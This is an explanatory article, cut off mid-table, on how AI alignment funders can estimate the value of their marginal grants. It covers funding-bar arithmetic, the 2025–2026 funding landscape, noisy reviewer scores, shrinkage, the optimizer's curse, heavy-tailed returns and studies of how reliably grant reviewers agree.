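# How funders can tell whether marginal alignment grants are still high value

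## What a marginal grant is and why its value is hard to see

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. People who work on AI policy try to shape the laws, standards and international agreements that govern how companies build these systems. AI companies do much alignment research themselves, and governments pay for some. Work outside companies and governments depends largely on a small group of foundations and funds that give grants to research groups, think tanks, training programmes and individuals.

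Alignment funders' budgets have grown very fast. Donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2026 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expected to commit more than $1 billion. A funder with that much to give needs to know what its next grant will achieve, and it cannot learn this from a list of past successes or from the record of its whole portfolio.

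### The average and the margin

Suppose a fund has $10 million, ten proposals that cost $1 million each, and, unrealistically, a way to measure the good each would do in common units. From best to worst, the proposals are worth 100, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 units. If the fund pays for all ten, it gets 200 units, an excellent average of 20 per million dollars. But the tenth grant adds only 0.4 units, a fiftieth of that average. If the fund had stopped after the seventh grant, it would have achieved 99 percent of the good and had $3 million left.

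If a fund does V(B) good with a budget of B dollars, the average value of its budget is V(B)/B, the total good divided by the total dollars. The marginal value is the slope of V at B, the good done by the next dollar spent. The marginal grant is the one the fund would add if it had slightly more money, or drop if it had slightly less.

A fund's average return can overstate the value of its next grant, and it falls slowly when that value drops. If the fund received another $10 million and wasted all of it, its average would still be 10 units per million. Suppose a second fund averages only 5 units per million but has an unfunded proposal worth 4 units. A donor with $1 million would do at least ten times as much good there as at the first fund, whose next proposal is worth at most 0.4 units.

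A funding bar is the lowest ratio of expected value to cost that a funder will accept for a grant. With a bar of 2 units per million, the fund in the example makes seven grants and saves the rest of its money. Once the fund has ranked its proposals, setting either the bar or the budget determines the other.

Marginal value can also vary within a large grant. An organisation may have done superb work with its first $5 million and have no good use for its next $5 million, or the other way round. One AI safety fund explains in *Our grantmaking process* that its evaluators look at how an applicant would use additional money, not only at the cost-effectiveness of its existing work.

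All these values depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant, including whether someone else would have paid. Suppose another funder would have paid for the best proposal in the example. Then the fund's $1 million freed $1 million of the other funder's money, and the fund caused whatever that money went on to produce, perhaps 3 units, instead of the proposal's 100. The fund's real total is then 103 units, not 200.

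### How funders decide

Many proposals come as applications, often in response to a funder's public call for the work it wants. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures invited ideas on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. Their call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and the funders expected to make a final decision within eight weeks.

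In active grantmaking, the funder's staff start the process by finding founders and designing projects to fund. They might read new research and ask its author what they would do with a million dollars, or sketch an organisation that ought to exist and look for someone to run it. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin with its staff's research. It also runs open calls such as *Project Tailwind* (2026), which seeks founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives.

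Next, someone investigates the application. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient, described this stage based on interviews with grantmakers. Investigators ask whether the idea makes sense, whether similar projects have worked, and whether the applicants can carry it out. They also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts, because applicants may present the facts in their own favor. AI safety grantmakers seldom estimate the value of a whole grant numerically, though rough cost-effectiveness calculations are common in some other fields of philanthropy. They mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants. They use numerical estimates for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress.

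The investigator usually writes a case for whoever approves the grant, who may be a senior colleague or the donor. Some funders use numbers at this stage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, has its evaluators enter numerical judgements into a shared allocation process. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, uses the same method and lets several donors share evaluators and split the cost of a grant.

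Funders can approve grants quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the active approval of one person besides the main investigator, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient approved a first $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Besides approving or rejecting a plan, a grantmaker can fund part of it, tie later payments to milestones, or urge the applicant to ask for more.

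This process makes it hard for a funder to find its own margin, because it leaves mostly written arguments by different people about dissimilar projects. Nobody can use these arguments to rank the projects from best to worst and read off the value of the lowest-ranked one.

### Who pays

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It reported a higher 2025 figure to 80,000 Hours, over $400 million, probably because that figure includes policy grants. The amounts in the table are for AI safety only, and most are rough estimates based on the funders' public statements.

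| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | over $1,000M | Funds research, policy and training, mainly with the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none known | $250M | Funds "AI resilience", which includes model safety |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Funds work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
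| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $20M–$40M | Runs grant rounds with outside evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $20M | Lets donors share evaluators and costs |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Runs an open platform on which individual regrantors decide |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no recent figure | $3M | Gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects |

Including a few smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both are somewhat too high because funders sometimes give through one another, which counts the same dollar twice. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so its funding bar largely sets the bar for the whole field. The growth is also very uneven, and the small funds that back individuals and untested projects have hardly grown.

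The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could change this picture. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In early December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had made $1 billion in new commitments over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. Those sums cover every cause it supports. AI resilience is one of its three initial priorities, which also include life sciences, and resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. It is unclear how much will reach alignment research.

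Very few people choose where all this money goes. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated, quickly and with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The estimate rises to 70 to 90 if it includes programme leaders, advisers and others in related roles. If the smaller group handles $1.8 billion a year, each member directs an average of $30 million to $60 million. A single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects.

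### What growth may do to the margin

More money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Pollard also cites an estimate that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

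These projections cover all causes, but 5 percent of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, enough to double what AI safety received in 2026. The money may not arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that the fortunes of existing donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI.

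How a larger budget changes the marginal grant depends on where good projects come from. On one view, a limited supply of them already exists and a sensible funder takes the best first, so every budget increase pushes the funder further down the list, as in the example. An older account from Peter Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gives this view some support. He wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety work, but that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent, ready projects it found. Funders may run short of people before they run short of ideas. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. A raise may achieve a great deal if it brings a researcher over from an AI company, but almost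 nothing if it goes to someone who would have stayed anyway.

The other view is that money creates projects. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them today builds groups that can use much more money later. Coefficient gives this as a reason for spending faster, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, applies the same reasoning to Coefficient's global health grants. In AI safety, Coefficient has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research. Grants of that size would have made little sense when the field spent $9 million a year. Organisations can also spend large sums on computing that they could not spend on salaries. If opportunities grow as quickly as budgets, the marginal grant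 in 2026 may be at least as good as the one in 2024.

We can't tell from the spending figures which of these views is right. Coefficient treats its rising commitments as a rough sign that it keeps finding work worth funding, and they may well be, but commitments would also rise if it had lowered its standards. Coefficient also expects to keep rejecting many good proposals, which is equally consistent with high standards and with staff having too little time to review them.

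### What hides the value of a grant

A business finds out fairly soon whether its last dollar was well spent, because it sees whether customers buy what it makes. An investor in start-ups gets a price each time a company raises money. A grantmaker has neither profits nor prices to go by. The people who stand to gain from safer AI do not pay the research group, so the group's survival shows only that some funder still likes it. Praise doesn't help much either, since grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that their power over money makes compliments hard to believe. Coefficient has a common standard for its global health and wellbeing grants, that each dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it does not apply this standard to AI safety.

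Results also come late, and some never become visible. A training programme may need years to show whether its graduates do important work. A safety technique may matter only for AI systems that do not exist yet. If a grant helps to prevent a disaster, there is no event to point to, and some policy work succeeds in private meetings that no one can write about. Funders also knowingly make grants that will probably fail, in the hope that a few great successes will make up for many failures, so one failed grant does not prove that the decision to fund it was bad. Spending has also grown rapidly. 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. A large share of that went out in the last two years, and most of it is too recent to judge.

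Even when a grant visibly succeeds, it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and started an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them. She may be right, but nobody knows what they would have done without the grant. Other funders also make a grant's effect harder to judge. A strong proposal is more likely to find money elsewhere, so its success overstates what any one funder added. If a proposal looks weak and everyone else has refused it, it depends entirely on the funder that says yes, but the others may have had good reasons to refuse. In policy work, many groups push for the same law, and each can honestly believe that its own effort got the law passed.

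## What noisy scores do to estimates at the funding line

Even if a funder managed to rank its proposals by having several reviewers score each one, the scores would contain errors. These errors would distort both the funder's choice of grants and its estimate of the marginal grant's value. Psychologists developed a simple model of such errors more than a century ago, and it shows how misleading a score at the funding line can be.

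### Score, true value and error

In the model, every score is a sum:

score = true value + error

The true value is the good the grant would do per dollar. The error is whatever else moves the score, such as a reviewer's mood or a misread budget. We assume that errors average out to zero and that each reviewer's error is independent of the true value and of other reviewers' errors. Real reviewers often share errors, but it helps to start with the simpler case.

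Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value:

reliability = variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Suppose the true values of a pool of applications follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. An average application is then worth 0, and about one in six is worth more than 1. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve and that a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.2. The error variance, which is the square of the errors' standard deviation, is then 4. This reliability is more pessimistic than the 0.31 to 0.5 that Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) calculated for five fellowship panels in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*.

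If k reviewers score each application and the funder averages their scores, the errors partly cancel and the error variance shrinks to 1/k of its size. When one reviewer's reliability is r, the reliability of the average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.2, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43 and nine give 0.69. The funder would need 36 to reach 0.9. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended at least four reviewers per application, but *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* calculated that the agency would need substantially more for the precision it asks of its scores.

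Reliability also depends on the pool of applications. If a funder halves the variance of true value by first screening out weak applications, one reviewer's reliability drops from 0.2 to 0.11, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn that measured reliability can even be zero among top proposals.

### Twice the budget, same applications

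Three reviewers score each application, and the funder pays for the top 20 percent. Its grants have an average true value of 0.92, and the grant at the line has an expected true value of 0.55. Then the budget doubles while the applications stay the same, so the funder pays for the top 40 percent. The average falls by about a third, to 0.63, and the expected value of the grant at the line falls by about 70 percent, to 0.17.

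| Reviewers | Share funded | Average true value | Marginal true value | Score at the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.16 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The grants funded with the extra money are worth 0.35 on average, but a funder that reports only on its whole portfolio won't see this figure. Tripling the number of reviewers helps at the 20 percent line but does very little at the 40 percent line. Even perfect scores would give a marginal value of only 0.25 at the 40 percent line, because it falls in the middle of the pool, where applications are most concentrated, so a funder there needs better applications more than better reviewing.

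The percentages depend on how much an average application is worth. If it were worth 2 units instead of 0, doubling the budget would lower the average value of funded grants from 2.92 to 2.63 (10 percent) and the marginal value from 2.55 to 2.17 (15 percent). The marginal value still falls further, but a funder with such a strong pool could double its budget without much worry. The example also assumes that the pool of applications stays the same. AI safety funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and if the number of equally good applications had grown as much, the funding line would have stayed where it was.

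### Shrinking the score

At the 20 percent line the score is 1.29, more than twice the expected true value of 0.55. High scores come partly from good applications and partly from lucky errors. The best estimate therefore lies closer to the average of the pool than the score does:

expected true value = pool average + reliability × (score − pool average)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example, it gives applications at the line an average true value of 0.43 × 1.29 = 0.55. Their true values have a standard deviation of 0.76, so nearly one in four is worse than an average application. An application that scores 0.3 points lower still has a 45 percent chance of being better than one at the line. Heyard and colleagues use this kind of overlap to decide which proposals are too close to call.

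If every application has the same number of equally reliable reviewers, shrinkage changes the estimates but not the ranking, so a funder with a fixed budget would pick the same grants either way. Shrinkage does change how many applications clear a fixed bar. A funder that wants every grant to have an expected true value of at least 1 would fund 26 percent of applications if it took scores at face value. With shrinkage, it would require a score of 2.33 and fund 6 percent.

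Adjusting for noise changes the ranking of applications when some scores are more reliable than others. An application with a score of 2 from one reviewer has an expected true value of 0.40, while one with an average of 1 from nine reviewers has an expected true value of 0.69. A bar on raw scores therefore favors applications that are harder to judge. If two groups of applications are equally good and the bar is 1.29, 28 percent of those with one reviewer pass, compared with 14 percent of those with nine. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, lists this among 31 known selection problems that a similar model can produce. In alignment, a new research agenda is probably harder to judge than another year of a training programme, so estimates of its value need more shrinkage.

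Many alignment grants are evaluated by only one main investigator. With one reviewer at a reliability of 0.2, the score at the 20 percent line would be 1.88 and the expected true value 0.38. An investigator who spends weeks on a grant may be far more reliable than that. But with one score per grant, the funder can't separate the investigator's errors from real differences between projects, so it doesn't know how much to shrink the scores toward the average.

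### Why chosen grants disappoint

Reviewers in the example are unbiased, since they overrate an application as often as they underrate it, yet the top-scoring 20 percent have an average score of 2.14 and an average true value of 0.92. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If a decision maker takes estimates at face value and picks the highest, the choice will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

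Their simplest case has three options whose true value is zero, with estimates that have an error of one standard deviation. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be 0.85 short. With 30 such options, the shortfall is about 2. It shrinks, though slowly, as the options' true values move apart. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and still expects to be 0.54 short. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in their original article, which had put this shortfall at 0.22.

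Picking the best option and estimating its value are separate problems. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments in which a manager adopts the treatment with the best result. Uncorrected estimates worked well for picking the treatment, but no single correction was best everywhere for estimating its value. When the treatments were nearly equal, the least biased method was cross-fitting, in which the analyst picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another.

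Applications near a funding line are nearly equal almost by definition, so a funder could borrow the idea by asking a reviewer who had no part in the decision to score the grants that only just passed. In the example, these new scores would average about 0.55, but they would be noisy, and the funder would need around 100 such grants to estimate the average to within 0.4. A public science agency has that many marginal grants in a year, but most alignment funders do not.

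### When a few grants carry most of the value

Bell curves poorly describe a field in which one project may achieve a hundred times as much as another. Suppose each standard deviation of quality multiplies the good a grant does by ten, and three reviewers judge quality with the same errors as before. The best 1 percent of applications then account for about half the value in the pool. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

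If the median application is worth one unit, a funder that pays for the top 20 percent of applications has an average grant worth 53 units and a marginal grant worth 16. If it pays for the top 40 percent, the average grant is worth 32 units and the marginal grant 7, so the average grant is about five times as good as the marginal one. With heavy tails, a funder's average return is an even worse guide to what it would achieve with more money.

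Heavy tails also change how much to shrink. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) studied tests in which Microsoft showed different versions of its Bing search engine to different users. Most changes to Bing did almost nothing, and a few outliers brought a large share of the gains. In that situation, the analyst should shrink a modestly good result hard, because it is probably luck, but barely shrink a huge one, because it is probably real. Shrinking every estimate by the same percentage can be worse than not shrinking at all, as *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found in simulations with very heavy tails.

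Azevedo and colleagues also calculated how large a measured gain Microsoft should require before adopting a change. If adoption cost nothing, the gain had to be at least 0.47 times its standard error, which is very weak evidence. If adoption cost the equivalent of a 0.01 percent gain in performance, the threshold was 2.39 standard errors. At five times that cost, it rose only to 3.61. So even a small adoption cost rules out most middling results, and increasing that cost raises the threshold less than one might expect.

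Bing's analysts had thousands of past tests and knew the size of the error in each. A grantmaker knows neither the distribution of project values nor the distribution of its own errors, and the errors may have heavy tails too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when only options with very high scores are accepted. The paper is about training AI models on imperfect rewards, but its proofs cover any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, then as the threshold rises without limit, the accepted options end up no better than options picked at random. If extreme errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the accepted options.

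Which case fits grantmaking probably depends on how the funder scores applications. A cost-effectiveness estimate that multiplies five guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so a very high estimate should make a funder suspicious. A score from 1 to 6 can't be wrong by that much, but it also can't show that one application is worth a hundred others.

### What hits-based giving justifies

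Heavy tails are the main reason alignment funders tolerate failure. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It still holds this view under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Its page *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation. The page also cites philanthropy's great successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and argues that one success on that scale would make up for many failures.

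The argument is sound but incomplete. A success as large as the Green Revolution would outweigh the cost of bad grants just as easily as the cost of good gambles that happened to fail, so a portfolio with one enormous success may contain a hundred grants that never had a real chance. To justify the last grant, a funder has to show that it had a fair chance of a large success, or enough value without one.

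In the heavy-tailed example, a marginal grant's chance of success falls sharply as the budget grows, while the portfolio's failure rate barely changes. If the best 1 percent of projects count as hits, 1,000 applications include ten. The 200 applications with the highest scores contain about nine of them, and the next 200 contain about one. An application's chance of being a hit is roughly 1 in 100 at the 20 percent line and about 1 in 470 at the 40 percent line. But doubling the budget raises the failure rate of the whole portfolio only from 96 percent to 98 percent, so a funder that expects to fail more than 90 percent of the time would see nothing wrong.

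A funder would also learn little by waiting for results. If 100 grants each have a 1 in 100 chance of being a hit, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count Open Philanthropy's hits and offered $1,500 to get it done. That count would be useful, but it would mostly measure the best grants. To learn about the margin, a funder would have to record which grants it nearly rejected and count the hits among those.

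A better defence of long shots is that a small grant can buy information. In a companion paper, whose abstract the newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes, Azevedo's team showed that when tails are very heavy, a company should test many ideas in small experiments instead of a few ideas in large ones. The result depends on small experiments revealing the big successes. In alignment, this seems plausible for a researcher who needs six months to show that a new technique works. It is much less plausible for a training programme whose graduates take a decade to prove themselves, and the defence doesn't apply to a grant that the funder would never follow up.

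Coefficient applies a bar for expected impact rather than treating risk as good in itself, and it asks investigators to forecast the odds of success. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic. Even if that suspicion is wrong, the optimizer's curse is a reason to lower its estimates for the grants it chooses.

### Errors that reviewers share

Averaging reviewers' scores removes errors only if the errors are independent. If reviewers trained together, read the same blogs or like the same research agenda, their errors go in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove them. Arbuzov measures this with the correlation between reviewers' biases. At a correlation of 0.9, a panel of twelve removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers would. The random part of the panel's error still falls to 0.29 of one reviewer's, so the panel is more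 consistent than a single reviewer but almost as biased.

Shared bias also makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. If a quarter of each reviewer's error variance in the bell-curve example is a taste that all reviewers share, any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.4 instead of 0.2, because both scores reflect the taste as well as the true value. The funder would then calculate a reliability of 0.67 for three reviewers, when the real figure is 0.33. At the 20 percent line, even after careful shrinkage, the funder would believe its marginal grant was worth 0.97, when the expected true value is 0.49. Adding reviewers doesn't remove the shared bias, so the real reliability never rises above 0.5.

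The danger seems greater in alignment than in public science because so few people investigate the field's grants. A second opinion from the same small group may add little. Outside reviewers would help if their biases were different, unless they knew so little about the subject that they added more error than they removed.

A funder can look for some of the biases its reviewers share by comparing applicants who just pass its funding line. If reviewers favor one group, the disfavored applicants who just pass should turn out better on average than the favored ones. In Arbuzov's model, if the bias adds b points to one group's scores and takes b from the other's, the gap in true value at the line is 2b times the reliability, provided the two groups are equally good overall. With three reviewers and a bias of half a point, the gap is 0.43. The funder can then lower the bar for the disfavored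 group until the gap closes. Arbuzov did not estimate this bias from a real panel, so the size of the effect in any actual fund is unknown.

### When disagreement means something

The model treats disagreement as pure error, and many grantmakers would object. If four reviewers are indifferent to a proposal and a fifth is enthusiastic, the fifth may have seen something the others missed. *Hits-Based Giving* likewise argues that consensus tends to filter out unusual ideas. For the same reason, some science funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done so since 2017.

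Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Many of these papers appeared elsewhere, so Wang could count their citations and compare ways of choosing which rejected papers to accept if the conference had room for 10 percent more. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn at random. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than the random draw. Picking the papers whose reviewers disagreed most, in either direction, had no clear advantage over chance either.

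This supports using the plain average to choose the next few grants, and the setting is closer to alignment research than most evidence on peer review. It does not settle whether a hits-based funder should use the average, because Wang measured average citations, and a lone enthusiast might still be better at spotting the rare paper that changes a field. He could find citation records for only 70 percent of the rejected papers. He also inferred enthusiasm from scores, whereas a reviewer with a single golden ticket has to choose one proposal and may know things that the score does not reflect. An alignment funder could test this on its own grants if its staff recorded separate scores before discussing each proposal and kept the scores for rejected proposals.

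## How far reviewers agree on the same application

The bell-curve example uses a reliability of 0.2 for one reviewer, which may look pessimistic. Several research teams have measured reliability by having many people score the same applications, nearly always in publicly funded science.

The most discouraging result came from a 2018 study led by Elizabeth Pier at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in which 43 reviewers scored 25 real applications for the R01, the standard NIH research grant. According to Erosheva and colleagues, the team estimated reliability at zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Reviewers differed in how they weighed strengths and weaknesses, though Pier told UW–Madison's news service that each was "internally very consistent."

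The team had only 83 scores, about three per application. For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues recruited 412 scientists to score 48 R01 applications, so each application received about 26 reviews. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers' scores, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer, and calculated that NIH would need 12 reviewers per application to reach 0.5.

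Reviewers agreed most about the applicant's qualifications, but even there the reliability with three reviewers was only about 0.3. For the significance of the research, a funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged applicants by counting papers and past grants. Two people can easily agree on those counts whether or not they predict good work. Alignment grantmakers also rely heavily on track records, so two investigators may agree about an applicant only because they read the same CV.

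### What happens when reviewers meet

NIH reviewers score applications alone and then discuss the better ones in a meeting. To see what the meeting adds, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, set up four panels of 8 to 12 experienced reviewers and gave them applications from one pool of 25. In each panel, three assigned reviewers first scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better half of its applications, and every member gave a final score. The 2018 result appears to use the first-round scores from this exercise, so the two results are not independent.

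The team measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that.

| Agreement | Before discussion | Assigned reviewers afterwards | Whole panel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Discussion made reviewers' scores more similar within each panel but less similar between panels. One application, which the team called Abel, had average first-round scores of 2.0, 2.7, 3.3 and 3.7 in the four panels. One panel dropped it before discussion, and the other three gave it final scores of 20, 29 and 50 on a scale from 10 to 90.

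The recordings suggest how this happens. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers had given a 4 to an application called Molloy. The chair remarked that 4 was a very high score after such serious concerns, and within moments all three changed it to a 5. Molloy's final score was 50 in that panel and 30 in another. The researchers counted 71 times when someone justified or challenged a score in this way, and they think each panel was working out its own meaning for the numbers.

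Only 12 applications reached discussion in more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels is imprecise, but other evidence points in the same direction. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly split 30 reviewers into two panels, gave both the same 65 applications and found that discussion did not improve reliability. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, mentions a Dutch study in which two panels that saw the same proposals agreed only a little more than chance. Discussion may also change few decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions* cites estimates that it moves 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line.

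If an alignment funder's staff talk first and score later, then, five similar scores may amount to little more than one opinion.

### Restriction of range

Screening out weak applications lowers a reviewer's reliability, sometimes steeply, as the bell-curve example showed. Suppose ten applications have true values of 1, 2, 3, up to 10, and a reviewer's errors have a variance of 2.25. The variance of true value is 8.25 over all ten applications but only 0.67 over the best three, so reliability falls from 0.79 to 0.23. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

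Erosheva and colleagues argue that Pier's study found zero reliability between reviewers largely because it covered a narrow range of applications. All 25 projects in it eventually won NIH funding, some after a revision, which puts them in roughly the top 18 percent. Erosheva's team studied the full range, using a random sample of 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 to a biomedical programme whose reviews the American Institute of Biological Sciences ran. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 in the NIH set and 0.37 in the other. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised this to 0.61 and 0.64, which the team considers good. When the team kept only about the top 70 percent of applications, its estimates fell to roughly zero in both sets.

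That fall is partly an artefact, because the team used the same scores to pick the top applications and to measure agreement about them. Picking by average score narrows the spread of the averages, including the part due to chance errors, but doesn't reduce the disagreement over each application. In a model with normally distributed scores and the NIH reliability of 0.34, an analyst who keeps the top half in this way gets an estimate of zero. New reviewers of those same applications would still have a reliability of 0.24 each.

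Restriction of range may not explain all of Pier's result either. Under the same model, one reviewer's reliability within the top 18 percent should be 0.10 if the NIH had picked those applications perfectly, and 0.21 if it had picked them by the average score of three reviewers. Forscher's larger study implies 0.08, even though half of its applications were early versions that the NIH had turned down. Strong applications may differ less than a bell curve suggests, or reviewers may find them harder to judge.

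Restriction of range also explains how reviewers can give similar scores and still be unreliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, compared four Norwegian funders that all score from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, a reviewer's score was on average 0.54 points from the application's mean, the smallest gap of the four. Yet Dam also had the lowest single-reviewer reliability, 0.18, because its applications scored so much alike. The Norwegian Cancer Society had a larger gap, 0.66 points, and the highest reliability, 0.29. Restriction of range may also help explain a finding from the European Union's Marie Curie research grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* found very high agreement among reviewers and suggested that this was partly because the proposals were strong.

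Erosheva's reply makes a good case for using peer review to reject weak applications, but it offers little support for using it to pick marginal grants. A funder deciding on marginal grants must choose between applications of nearly equal rank, which reviewers have the least basis for telling apart. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined whether pairs of reviewers put applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones.

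If applications with similar scores are nearly equal in value, a funder loses little by picking the wrong one. But if value is heavy-tailed, two applications with the same score may differ tenfold in value, and the choice matters a great deal. Studies of reviewer agreement can't show which is true, because they compare reviewers' scores and don't measure the results of the grants.

### Ordinary pools and more reviewers

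Most studies of ordinary applicant pools put one reviewer's reliability at about 0.2 to 0.35. *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) analysed about 10,000 ratings of 2,331 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found a reliability of 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in the sciences. Reviewers the applicants nominated also gave higher ratings than those the council picked. An alignment grantmaker who phones the referees on an applicant's list should probably expect them to be more favourable too.

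In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. The funders averaged about 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviewers for each application to reach 0.75.

The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* gives a reliability of 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. This almost exactly matches the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts 0.67 with nine reviewers from the figure for three. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* points out that nine reviewers are exceptionally hard to find. The UK funder that tested this got them by having applicants review one another, which also made the process 53 to 65 percent faster than its usual calls.

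| Study | Applications | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, mostly strong | 0.08 | 0.20 |
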